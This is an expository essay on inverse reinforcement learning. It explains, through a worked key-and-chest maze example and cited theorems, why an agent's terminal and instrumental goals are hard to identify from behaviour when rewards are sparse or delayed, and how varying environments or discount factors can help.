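# Inferring an agent's goals from behaviour when rewards are sparse and delayed

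## What is being inferred, and why late rewards make it hard

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. In machine learning this is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL infers a reward from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that earns a given reward. Engineers use IRL to teach machines by demonstration. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety researchers), Steinhardt and Evans describe a more ambitious proposal to have AI systems learn human values from human behaviour.

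The question predates the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Kalman asked in 1964 whether the costs a controller is minimising can be inferred from its optimal behaviour, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). Russell (1998) posed the problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Economists still have their own version, dynamic discrete choice, which Rawat and Rust (2026) survey alongside IRL in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists mostly want to predict what people will do in circumstances nobody has observed, such as how Danes would buy cars under a tax Denmark has never had. Describing past behaviour is not enough for such predictions, because they also depend on what people wanted for its own sake and what they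 pursued only as a means to it.

### The key and the chest

An agent walks through a maze of tiles and picks up any key it steps onto. Stepping onto a chest opens it only if the agent has a key, and opening it uses up the key. An observer watches one run, in which the agent goes to a key, picks it up, and opens a chest ten steps later.

The run fits three explanations of why the agent took the key. In the chest-only explanation, the agent wants only the chest and needs the key to open it. In the key-and-chest explanation, it wants the chest but also likes having keys, and would take one even if there were no chest. In the habit explanation, it picks up keys out of a habit formed by past experience, with no goal behind the act.

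A Markov decision process (MDP) gives these explanations an exact form by modelling a world in which an agent acts one step at a time. In the maze, a state records where the agent is, whether it has a key and which chests are still shut. The actions are steps in the four directions. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so how the agent got its key doesn't affect whether the key works.

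The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the rule may be random ("with a key in hand, step toward the chest nine times in ten"). *Reward* is the number that says how good a state or action is in itself, at the moment it occurs. On the chest-only explanation, opening the chest has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0, the key included. The *discount factor*, gamma for short, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. *Value* is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from a state onward:

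value = expected sum of (reward now + gamma × reward one step later + gamma² × reward two steps later + …)

Suppose gamma is 0.95 and the agent is holding the key, ten steps from the chest's reward of 1. Only one term of the sum is above zero, so the value is 0.95¹⁰ × 1, or about 0.60. At five steps, the value is 0.77. The key's own reward is 0 throughout. If the agent stood on the same tile without a key, and the maze contained no other, the value would also be 0. The key is therefore worth 0.60 at ten steps to an agent that looks ahead, which will go out of its way to get it much as if the key were good in itself.

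### Ends and means

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants only because it leads to something else. In an MDP, a terminal goal appears in the reward function, while a purely instrumental goal appears only in the value function. Philosophers also use the term "intrinsic value" when discussing terminal goals, which is different from "intrinsic reward", the engineering term for a bonus that encourages exploration.

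An object can be rewarding in itself and also a means to a later reward. Under the key-and-chest explanation, the key might have a reward of 0.2 of its own, and picking it up would then be worth 0.2 + 0.60 = 0.80. The 0.60 is the chest's reward of 1 discounted over ten steps, so adding it to the chest's reward would count the same reward twice.

Chess has the same structure, and every player knows its rewards. Rawat and Rust give them as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Capturing a queen earns no reward by itself, but someone who watched a hundred games without knowing the rules could easily think the goal was to capture pieces.

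Habit falls outside the distinction because it is a policy with no reward behind it. This is hard to express in an MDP because, as Cao and colleagues point out, an observer can always credit the agent with a reward for exactly the action it takes in each state. A habit then looks like a preference for the habitual actions themselves.

### What the observer has and what the observer seeks

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the usual formal version, the observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and the agent's policy, but not the reward function.

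Real observers have to estimate the policy from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Cao and colleagues show that this is possible with enough data, because if the record visits every state many times, the observer can count how often the agent took each action there. But knowing the policy is not enough to determine the reward. A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out, up to harmless changes such as adding a constant, and there are proofs that behaviour in one unchanging environment does not identify it. According to Cao and colleagues, the main difficulty is separating immediate rewards from future ones, which in the maze means separating the 0.2 from the 0.60.

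The observer also needs an assumption about how the agent's goals lead to actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this the behavioural model. In the simplest model, the agent always takes the best action. A *noisily rational* agent instead picks better actions with exponentially higher probability but sometimes errs. Suppose the agent must choose between the key, worth 0.60 because of the chest, and a coin worth 0.30 immediately. If the noise level is 0.1, the odds in favour of the key are e to the power (0.60 − 0.30)/0.1, or about twenty to one. With such a model, the observer can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior probability of each candidate reward by the probability of each observed action under that candidate. The candidates with the largest products are the most probable.

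The inferred reward describes what the agent acts on, which may differ from the reward it was trained on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated trained agents that kept their skills in new surroundings but pursued the wrong goal.

### Sparse rewards

A reward is *sparse* when it is zero at almost every step. If the run through the maze lasts thirty steps, only one of them is rewarded. Each of the other twenty-nine is consistent with any reward that lies further along the same path. A recording that stops early contains no reward, so one that ends just after the agent reaches the key shows only that the agent went to the key.

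Much real data leaves out the outcome the agent was working toward. Steinhardt and Evans observe that internet services hold vast numbers of short snapshots of different people and far fewer long records of any one person. Even the long records have predictable gaps. A student's visits to the course notes leave a trace online, but the exam and internship the student was working toward mostly do not.

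Even complete recordings leave a further problem, which the same essay illustrates with a person who spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of an important goal on day 100. An observer who believes that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 per cent of the days correctly. An observer who understands the plan will predict all of them, but only if everything else they believe about the person is right; a few small errors about how the person plans the days bring the score below 99 per cent. So an observer who ranks explanations by how well they predict the next act can choose the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection themselves. People who study for an exam study differently from people who study for pleasure, and the correct explanation should predict such details better. They doubt that it always will, because language models built on grammatical structure had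 predicted text less well than models that ignored it. That precedent shows that a more realistic-looking model can predict less well, but not how often this happens with goals.

### Delayed rewards

A reward is *delayed* when it arrives many steps after the actions that earned it. Delay and sparsity often occur together, but they are separate properties. A worker who is paid every day for work done a month earlier has delayed rewards, but not sparse ones. Someone who finds a banknote on the pavement once a year has a sparse reward with no delay.

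When rewards are delayed, the agent's choices also depend on its patience, which the observer cannot see either. At the fork described earlier, one way leads to a coin worth 0.30 and the other to the key. With gamma at 0.95, the distant chest is worth 0.60 and the agent takes the key. With gamma at 0.8, the chest is worth only 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11, and an agent that cared only for the chest and the coin would take the coin. If the observer sees the agent take the key and then open the chest, the agent could be patient and have no liking for keys, or it could be impatient and get a reward of 0.2 or more from the key itself. With gamma at 0, the agent considers only the reward at the present step, so picking up a key could only mean that keys are rewarding.

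Most work on IRL avoids this problem by fixing the discount factor in advance. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, treat it as unknown and find that more reward functions then fit the same behaviour, as in the fork example. They give the practical example of intensive care units, which differ in how quickly they wean patients off ventilators. A unit that weans aggressively may have the same aims as a slower one but give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's state.

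Guessing the discount factor, gamma, is risky. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that for the standard behavioural models, in any world where actions affect what happens next, even a slight error in gamma removes the guarantee that the same behaviour is optimal under the inferred reward and the true one. The proof only classifies pairs of rewards as equivalent or not, so it doesn't show how bad the consequences of a slight error would be.

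An agent's patience need not follow a fixed gamma either. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last possible day. They first ran IRL assuming that Alice is rational apart from some random noise. After she had waited six days, the inferred probability that she did not care about the task was close to 1. When she then completed it, the estimate returned to roughly its starting value, because under that assumption only a large amount of noise could explain the whole sequence. They also ran a version that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people weigh immediate costs so heavily that they keep postponing what they had planned to do. That version never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. Beyond this toy case, an observer who misjudges how an agent handles delay will also misjudge the agent's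 goals.

Densely rewarded tasks mostly avoid both problems. In a maze with a coin on every tile, where the agent gets each reward as it steps on the tile, its choice at every junction shows which of two rewards it prefers, and gamma hardly matters because both are immediate. Route choice is fairly similar, since a driver puts up with a road's traffic and hills while driving on it, and the record shows where the trip ended. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, to their knowledge the largest published application of IRL.

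### Where the explanations predict different acts

The three explanations of the key agree about the original run. They come apart when the maze changes.

| Maze | Chest-only | Key-and-chest | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key, one chest | Takes the key | Takes the key | Takes the key |
| Spare keys off the route | Leaves them | Fetches them, if it likes keys enough | Takes only those on its usual path |
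| Keys but no chests | Has no reason to take any | Collects them | Takes those on its usual path |
| Usual way to the key blocked | Finds another way | Finds another way | Goes without |

We can calculate how much an agent must like keys before it will make a detour for one. Suppose the agent holds one key, the chest is ten steps away, and a spare key lies two steps off the route, so fetching it adds four steps. With gamma at 0.95, the detour lowers the chest's value from 0.60 to 0.49, so it is worthwhile only if the spare key's own reward is above about 0.12. An agent that values a key at 0.05 will walk past, exactly as the chest-only agent does, and the observer learns only that any liking for keys is small.

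In the maze without chests, a chest-only agent has nothing to gain, so all its actions are equally good and it may wander onto a key by chance. Placing a coin in the opposite direction fixes this, since an agent with no use for keys will then go for the coin. The agent must also know that there are no chests. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. An observer who assumes the person knew will conclude that they wanted a walk. Similarly, if an agent gathers keys because it expects a chest round the corner, an observer who assumes it knows there are no chests will wrongly conclude that it values keys for their own sake.

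Researchers disagree about how much an observer can infer about an agent's goals, and how. Some argue that behaviour in a single setting cannot separate means from ends, while others argue that changing the maze or the delay can. An observer could reasonably prefer the simplest reward that fits the behaviour, which would be a single reward at the chest, or model the agent's planning in detail, including its errors and impatience. Other researchers treat intermediate steps, such as getting the key, as goals in their own right.

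## The case that behaviour in one setting cannot separate means from ends

Suppose an observer can watch the agent in one maze for as long as they like, and knows where every step leads, the agent's discount factor and how noisy its choices are. There is a strong argument that even this observer cannot tell whether the agent wants the key for its own sake. Many different reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour in that maze, down to the rate of mistakes, and only some of them assign any reward to the key itself.

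The simplest example is a constant reward. If every action in every state earns the same amount, then any policy is optimal. Cao and colleagues give this as a pathological case of a problem that Russell recognised as ill-posed in 1998. In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards would make a given policy optimal and found that there was no unique answer.

A constant reward is easy to dismiss, though, because it would fit a run in the opposite direction as well as it fits the agent's run to the chest. It also fails if the agent is noisily rational, since such an agent would move at random if all its options were equally good, and this one heads for the key nineteen times out of twenty. A serious version of the argument needs rewards that predict the agent's choices precisely but differ on whether the key is a means or an end.

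### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described such rewards in 1999. Their method, potential-based shaping, starts by giving every state a number, its potential. The reward for each step then changes by

gamma × (potential of the next state) − (potential of the present state)

Take a gamma of 0.9 and a chest worth 1. Let the potential be 0.5 in every state where the agent holds the key and 0 in every other state. The rewards in the maze become:

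| Step | Chest-only reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking without a key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picking up the key | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Walking with the key in hand | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Opening the chest, which uses up the key | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, the agent seems to value keys nearly as much as chests. But suppose the chest is right next to the key, so the agent picks up the key on its first step and opens the chest on its second. The shaped return from the start is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. If only the chest gives a reward, the return is still 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

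The match also holds when the chest is farther away. If the agent opens the chest ten steps after picking up the key, it gets 0.45 at once, loses 0.05 on each of the nine steps in between, and gets 0.5 at the end. With discounting, that adds up to about 0.35, the same as a single reward of 1 after ten steps. An agent that picks up the key and never uses it loses 0.05 on every later step, forever. Those losses have a discounted total of 0.45, which cancels the initial gain. An agent that cares only about chests would also get a total of zero from that behaviour.

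The sums agree because each state's potential is added on the step into that state and subtracted on the next step. After discounting, the two terms cancel. Only the starting state's potential is left, and it is subtracted whatever the agent does next, so the ranking of the agent's options stays the same. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as inflating the reward in the current period and decreasing it in the next.

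Noise in the agent's choices does not help the observer, because a noisily rational agent makes the same mistakes at the same rate with or without shaping. Such an agent chooses according to the differences between the total values of its options, and shaping shifts the values of all the options in a state by the same amount. Kang (2026) gives a short proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, showing that the shift multiplies the numerator and denominator of an action's probability by the same factor, which cancels.

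A plain bonus for keys, unlike shaping, can change which option the agent chooses. Suppose picking up a key gives a reward of 0.45, holding it carries no penalty, and the chest still gives 1. The return from the two-step run is then 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35. Now suppose there is also a coin worth 1 at the start, and the agent must choose between the coin and the key and chest. The chest-only agent takes the coin, because 1 is more than 0.9, and the shaped agent does the same. The agent with the bonus goes for the key, because 1.35 is more than 1.

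The gap widens if the agent can put a key down and pick it up again. With the plain bonus, doing this earns 0.45 every second step, for a discounted total of about 2.37, so the agent would rather repeat it forever than open the chest. With the shaped reward, putting the key down subtracts 0.5 one step later, which exactly cancels the 0.45 after discounting. So an observer watching a single maze that offers the right choices can rule out some kinds of liking for keys, but not a liking whose reward is cancelled later.

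### One free number for every state

Shaping shows that some rewards are indistinguishable. Cao and colleagues described all the rewards that fit a given policy. They assume a noisily rational agent that maximises its reward plus a small bonus, weighted by the noise level lambda, for keeping its choices varied. Economists usually assume instead that the agent always takes its best option but has passing preferences that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that, with suitable settings, the two models give the same choice probabilities, so results about one carry over to the other.

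Theorem 1 in Cao and colleagues' paper concerns a fixed policy that gives every action some chance. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward under which the agent follows that policy and has v as its value function:

reward(s, a) = lambda × log policy(a | s) + v(s) − gamma × expected v(next state)

The first term contains everything the observer learns from behaviour. Policy(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Its logarithm is zero for an action the agent always takes and increasingly negative for rarer ones. The term v(s) is the value of the current state, including the small bonus for variety. The last term is the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states the action could lead to. The observer knows lambda, gamma and the transition probabilities, but cannot determine v from the agent's behaviour.

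The first half of the proof shows that every reward that produces the policy must have this form. For a noisily rational agent, lambda times the log-probability of an action equals the action's total worth minus the value of the state. The total worth is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Solving for the immediate reward gives the formula, with v as the agent's true value function.

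The other half starts from an arbitrary v, builds the reward from the formula and checks that the agent's value function equals v. Suppose the value function were higher than v somewhere, and take the state where the excess is largest. Substituting the reward into the equation for value shows that this excess is at most gamma times itself. A positive number can't satisfy that bound when gamma is below 1, so there is no excess. The same reasoning rules out a shortfall.

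A small example shows how much freedom this leaves. At the start, the agent chooses between the key and a coin. Taking the coin ends the run. After taking the key, the agent's only move is to open the chest, which also ends the run. Gamma is 0.9, the noise level is 0.1, and the agent takes the key 95 per cent of the time. All four of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | v(start) | v(key in hand) | Reward for key | Reward for coin | Reward for chest |
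|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest-only | 0.91 | 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Key-only | 0.91 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Log-policy | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.30 | 0 |

In each case, the reward for the key plus 0.9 times the reward for the chest is about 0.29 more than the reward for the coin. With a noise level of 0.1, this gives the observed odds of nineteen to one in favour of the key. We can infer from the agent's choices how much better the route through the key and the chest is than the coin, but not how much of that advantage comes from the key and how much from the chest.

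Counting shows that behaviour also leaves the reward undetermined in larger problems. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. A policy contains only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so one number per state remains free. A maze of thirty tiles with one key and one chest has up to 120 states, counting whether the agent holds the key and whether the chest is open. If the agent can move in four directions, the observer must infer 480 rewards from 360 independent probabilities. Even with unlimited data, which would make those probabilities exact, 120 numbers would remain free. Only one of them corresponds to the usual harmless freedom to add a constant to every reward.

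Researchers call a reward *partially identifiable* when data narrow it down to a family of rewards but not to a single one. As Kang states the result, for fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, two rewards give a noisily rational agent the same policy, and so belong to the same family, if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping. The observer has therefore learned a good deal about the reward, but not whether the key is an end or a means.

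*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result from small mazes with a finite list of tiles to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as the position of a robot's arm. Because the paper uses runs of a fixed length, the potential must also be zero once the run is over. In the key example, an agent still holding the key on the last step therefore loses the full 0.5. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also find that the observer can change the reward in any way, without contradicting the observed behaviour, in situations that have zero probability of occurring. For example, if a room in the maze has no door, the agent's behaviour can't reveal how rewarding it would find being there.

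One way to resolve the ambiguity within the same maze is to assume that rewards depend only on the agent's state, not on its actions. Kang notes that such a reward can be identifiable up to a constant if the transition probabilities meet a certain condition, which an ordinary maze with walls can meet. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is and wastes a step. By comparing how often the agent bumps into the wall with how often it moves on, the observer can work out how much more the agent values the next tile than the present one. Doing this across the whole maze, including the step onto the key, gives v up to a constant.

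This exception is real, but it holds only under narrow conditions. All the information comes from the agent's mistakes, so an agent that never bumps into walls provides none. If the agent bumps into walls because it sees badly, the observer will mistake poor eyesight for indifference. The observer also has to assume from the start that actions carry no reward of their own. Rawat and Rust say that economic applications rarely satisfy this assumption, since what people get out of a choice usually depends on the action itself.

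### Methods that mistake plans for tastes

The log-policy explanation in the example sets v to zero everywhere, so the reward for each action is the noise level times the log of its probability. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call it the myopic reward. It fits the observed behaviour perfectly, and anyone can compute it without considering the future.

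The log-policy reward expresses the habit explanation of the key as a preference. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so every state has a value of zero, wherever the agent's actions lead. An agent with this reward therefore never has a reason to plan. If someone rearranges the maze but keeps the same states and actions, the agent will go on choosing exactly as before.

Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption. They are referring to maximum entropy IRL, a popular family of algorithms that treats a run as exponentially more likely the higher its total reward. They compare this model with an agent that plans ahead, and conclude that the model in effect makes the probability of each action depend only on that action's immediate reward, which means treating v as constant in Theorem 1. The method then treats picking up the key as rewarding in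 itself, when all of its attraction actually comes from the chest.

Kang makes the same point about adversarial IRL, in which one program learns to distinguish the expert's steps from an imitator's, while the imitator is trained to make its steps harder to distinguish. The first program learns a score for how good each action is compared with the alternatives. This score mixes immediate reward with future value, and extracting a reward from it requires a separate argument for how to tell the two apart.

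The criticism does not apply to maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version of maximum entropy IRL that Rawat and Rust describe. It computes the value of each state by working backward from future rewards and derives the choice probabilities from those values, so its demonstrator does plan ahead. But this assumption does not determine v either, because every explanation in the example except the log-policy one involves an agent that plans ahead.

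### The economists' version

Economists knew about this problem well before Cao and colleagues wrote about it. Rawat and Rust trace it through work by Hotz and Miller in 1993 and Rust in 1994. Kang writes that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that, in the standard economic model, any two sets of preferences behind the same choice probabilities differ by a potential that depends only on the state. This is the same family of rewards, described in different terms.

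Economists usually solve this problem by assuming that they know the reward of one action, the *anchor action*, in every state. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the cost of a new engine is specified in the model rather than estimated. Rawat and Rust describe a more recent study of people who read fiction in instalments, where the anchor is stopping reading, which has a reward of zero.

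If every state has an anchor, the observer can recover everything else in three steps. First, the ratio of two actions' probabilities gives the difference between their total worths. Second, because the anchor's immediate reward is known, its probability in each state gives an equation relating that state's value to the values of the states the anchor leads to. These equations have exactly one solution, v. Third, the observer substitutes v into the formula from Theorem 1 to get the remaining rewards.

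Kang says that the anchor is a normalisation and does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust say that it is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions even when the model fits the data perfectly. The two claims are compatible because an observer can fit any policy with any anchor, so a good fit does not show that the anchor is right.

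Suppose the observer takes the coin to be worth 0.61 and the chest to be worth 1. The agent's choices then imply that the key has no reward of its own. If the chest is really worth 0.8 to the agent, the same choices imply that the key is worth 0.18. An observer who overestimates how much the agent likes chests will therefore miss that it also likes keys. An observer who instead sets the key's reward to zero has assumed that the agent wants the key only as a means, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

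Anchors are much more convincing when outside evidence supports them, as an invoice does for the price of a bus engine. It is harder to say what evidence could support an anchor for an unfamiliar agent in a maze, since how much it likes chests is as uncertain as how much it likes keys.

### Whether the ambiguity matters

The choice among rewards in the family makes no practical difference to predicting what the agent will do in the same maze. They all predict the same behaviour, so the observer can pick whichever one is convenient. The same is true for an engineer who only wants a machine that copies the demonstrator under the same conditions.

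Some changes are safe as well. Suppose someone makes the coin more attractive by a known amount, say 0.5. Every explanation then adds 0.5 to its reward for the coin, and they continue to agree. But suppose that the run now ends as soon as the agent takes the key, so that it never reaches the chest, and the agent knows this. The explanations now disagree sharply:

| Explanation | Original maze | Coin worth 0.5 more | Run ends at the key |
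|---|---|---|---|
| Chest-only | Key, 19 to 1 | Coin, about 8 to 1 | Coin, over 400 to 1 |
| Mixed | Key, 19 to 1 | Coin, about 8 to 1 | Coin, about 5 to 1 |
| Key-only | Key, 19 to 1 | Coin, about 8 to 1 | Key, 19 to 1 |
| Log-policy | Key, 19 to 1 | Coin, about 8 to 1 | Key, 19 to 1 |

Making the coin more attractive does not change where any action leads. Ending the run early does, because it removes the connection between the key and the chest, which was the only reason the explanations were equivalent. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards indistinguishable under one set of transition probabilities can predict different behaviour under another.

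A more careful objector could reply that potential-based shaping is harmless even then. As Cao and colleagues acknowledge, Ng, Harada and Russell's result holds in every environment, whereas Cao and colleagues' own family of rewards is tied to one set of transition probabilities. The mixed explanation in the table assigns a reward of 0.45 to taking the key, whatever happens next, but under the original shaping rule the added reward depends on the state the agent ends up in. When the run ends at the key, there is no next state with a key in hand, so the shaping term is zero and the prediction is the same as the chest-only one.

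If two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible maze, at least for an agent with the same discount factor, the objector can reasonably say that they describe one goal in two ways. But an observer can only use this equivalence if they know the potential, because they have to recalculate the shaping term for the new maze. The agent's behaviour gives them only a single figure for each action in each state, so they cannot tell how much of the 0.45 is shaping and how much is a real liking for keys. The 0.45 disappears in the new maze if it is all shaping, and stays if it is a real liking.

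Most reasons for inferring goals involve changes of this kind, such as Denmark's untried car tax. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy does.

Rawat and Rust cite an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by a method that mixes the reward with the dynamics of the original body failed completely. A method designed to separate the two produced a reward from which the ant could learn a new way to crawl. The failure is what the theory predicts, but the experiment compares two whole training methods, so it does not isolate the effect of the ambiguity.

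Rawat and Rust point to work showing that some important predictions about a new setting are the same for every reward in the family, so an observer can sometimes make them without knowing the agent's exact goal. But whether the agent would still take the key if it opened nothing depends on which of those rewards it has.

Observing the agent in a second environment, or with a second discount factor, can often supply the missing v. But Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, no number of environments will fully identify the reward. For example, an agent that loves rain and an agent that hates it will act alike in every maze if neither can do anything about the rain. The key is different, because the agent can choose whether to pick it up.

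## The case that changing the setting or the delay can separate them

When several rewards fit an agent's behaviour in the original maze, an observer who can change the maze can often find out which one the agent has. The distance between the key and the chest is one of the easiest things to change.

### A snack now or a chest later

Suppose an agent must choose between a snack worth 0.5, which it can eat at once, and a key to a chest worth 1. The discount factor, gamma, is 0.95 per step. When the chest is 10 steps away, the key is worth 0.60 as a means of opening it, so an agent that wants only the chest takes the key. If the observer moves the chest to 15 steps away, the key is worth only 0.46, and the agent switches to the snack. An agent that values the key itself at 0.6 takes the key both times, because the key alone is worth more than the snack however far away the chest is.

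An agent with a weaker liking for keys will also switch eventually, and the distance at which it does so shows how strong the liking is:

| Key's own reward | Distance at which the agent first prefers the snack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 steps |
| 0.1 | 18 steps |
| 0.2 | 24 steps |
| 0.4 | 45 steps |
| 0.6 | Never |

The table assumes that the observer knows gamma and the chest's reward. If the observer knows neither, an agent that switches at 24 steps might have no liking for keys and simply value the chest at 1.65. A second snack, worth 0.3, distinguishes the two, because the agent that likes keys switches at 45 steps and the other at 34. But a more patient agent, with a gamma of 0.976 and a chest worth 0.88, would also switch at 24 and 45 steps without any liking for keys. With a third snack, worth 0.15, this agent switches at 73 steps, while the agent that likes keys never does, because the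 chest's contribution shrinks towards zero as the delay grows and only the key's own reward is left.

### Which ambiguities an experiment can remove

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity about an agent's reward into two kinds. The first, representational ambiguity, remains whatever the observer does. If every reward doubles, or rises by the same amount, the agent behaves as before in every possible environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states differ from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 only in their units. The constant reward discussed earlier is also an example of this kind, because an indifferent agent could happen to act as if it wanted the chest in every maze.

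Experimental ambiguity covers all other cases, where two rewards fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in some environment. Amin and Singh argue that only this kind matters and that observing the agent in new environments can remove it. Potential-based shaping, which does not change optimal behaviour in any environment, does not arise in their analysis. They consider only rewards that depend on the state the agent arrives in, whereas a shaping term also depends on the state it has just left.

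One example of experimental ambiguity is a grid in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on some of those paths. Moving the walls reveals that it likes y. In a further maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven. If the discount factor, gamma, were 0.95 per step and the agent stayed wherever it ended up, y would have to be worth at least 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent, as much as x, because x can be as few as seven steps further away.

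Amin and Singh give a two-stage procedure for an observer who can build any environment. The first stage finds the best and worst states by a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or move to its partner. Each round halves the number of candidates, and one environment can include all the pairs in a round. In the second stage, the agent chooses in every other state between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst.

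Suppose an open chest is the best state, worth 1 per step, the worst state is worth 0, and holding a key is worth 0.2. The agent gives up the key for a 50 or 25 per cent chance of the best state, with the worst state otherwise, but keeps it when the chance is 12.5 per cent. The key must therefore be worth between 0.125 and 0.25. Each further gamble halves this range, and about seven gambles in total are enough to find the value to within 0.01.

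The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. The maze with 120 states would need about 21 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven to run rounds of gambles in all the remaining states at once. But the observer must see what the agent would do in every state and be able to move it from any state to any other. Amin and Singh themselves call this degree of control unrealistic.

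*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes a simpler search for an observer who can add known rewards to the agent's. In each state, the agent can stay or leave for a reference state worth 0. The observer might add a penalty of 0.5 for each step the agent holds a key. If the agent drops the key, it values holding the key at less than 0.5 a step, and the observer tries a smaller penalty. The number of demonstrations no longer depends on the number of states. The known sizes of the penalties also fix the scale of the reward, leaving only an additive constant undetermined.

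An observer who can't choose the settings has no such guarantee. Amin and colleagues point out that if the same task keeps coming up, the observer learns nothing new about the reward, but can still predict behaviour in that task from what the agent did before. They instead prove that a machine that acts on a person's behalf, and sees the right behaviour after each serious error, will make at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such errors, where d is the number of states and ε is the largest loss the person will tolerate.

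In the case between these extremes, the observer can move the maze's walls but can't change its rules. Amin and Singh recommend a greedy rule that picks the environment that would rule out the most candidate rewards in the worst case. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as much. Computing the best next maze exactly is impractical, so they approximate it by sampling.

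They tested this on simulated ten-by-ten grids in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. From a single maze, even the best of the many methods they tried misjudged at least one square by more than 5 on average, an error far too large to detect a reward of 1. They report that choosing further mazes greedily was effective. The simulated agents were perfectly rational and had fixed rewards, as the theory assumes, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on other agents.

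### When two settings are enough

An observer may need only two settings to infer the reward of a noisily rational agent, because the agent's rate of mistakes shows how strongly it prefers one option to another. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if agents with the same reward act under two different discount factors, or under sufficiently different transition probabilities.

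The earlier choice between a coin and a key shows how. The agent took the key 19 times out of 20 when gamma was 0.9 and the noise level was 0.1, and several explanations fitted equally well. They no longer agree when gamma is 0.5:

| Explanation | Gamma 0.9 | Gamma 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest-only (chest 1, key 0) | Key, 19 to 1 | Coin, about 3 to 1 |
| Mixed (chest 0.5, key 0.45) | Key, 19 to 1 | Key, about 2.6 to 1 |
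| Key-only (chest 0, key 0.90) | Key, 19 to 1 | Key, 19 to 1 |

Suppose the observer sees the agent choose the coin over the key by three to one at the lower gamma. The odds imply that the route through the key was worth 0.29 more than the coin at the higher gamma and is worth 0.11 less at the lower one. Gamma affects only the chest's reward, which comes one step later. Lowering gamma by 0.4 reduced the route's advantage by 0.40, so the chest must be worth 1, which explains the whole reduction without the key.

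The general proof works in the same way. Each setting gives a formula for the reward that contains one unknown number per state, the value v. Because the reward is the same in both settings, the observer can equate the two formulas and solve for the unknowns. This succeeds if the pair of settings is *value-distinguishing*. As Rolland and colleagues state the condition, take any two functions v₁ and v₂ that assign a number to each state, and suppose that for every state s and every action

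v₁(s) − gamma₁ × expected v₁(next state) = v₂(s) − gamma₂ × expected v₂(next state)

where each expectation uses the transition probabilities of its own setting. The pair is value-distinguishing if this can happen only when at least one of the functions is constant. Otherwise, the observer could change the reward in a way that goes unnoticed in both settings.

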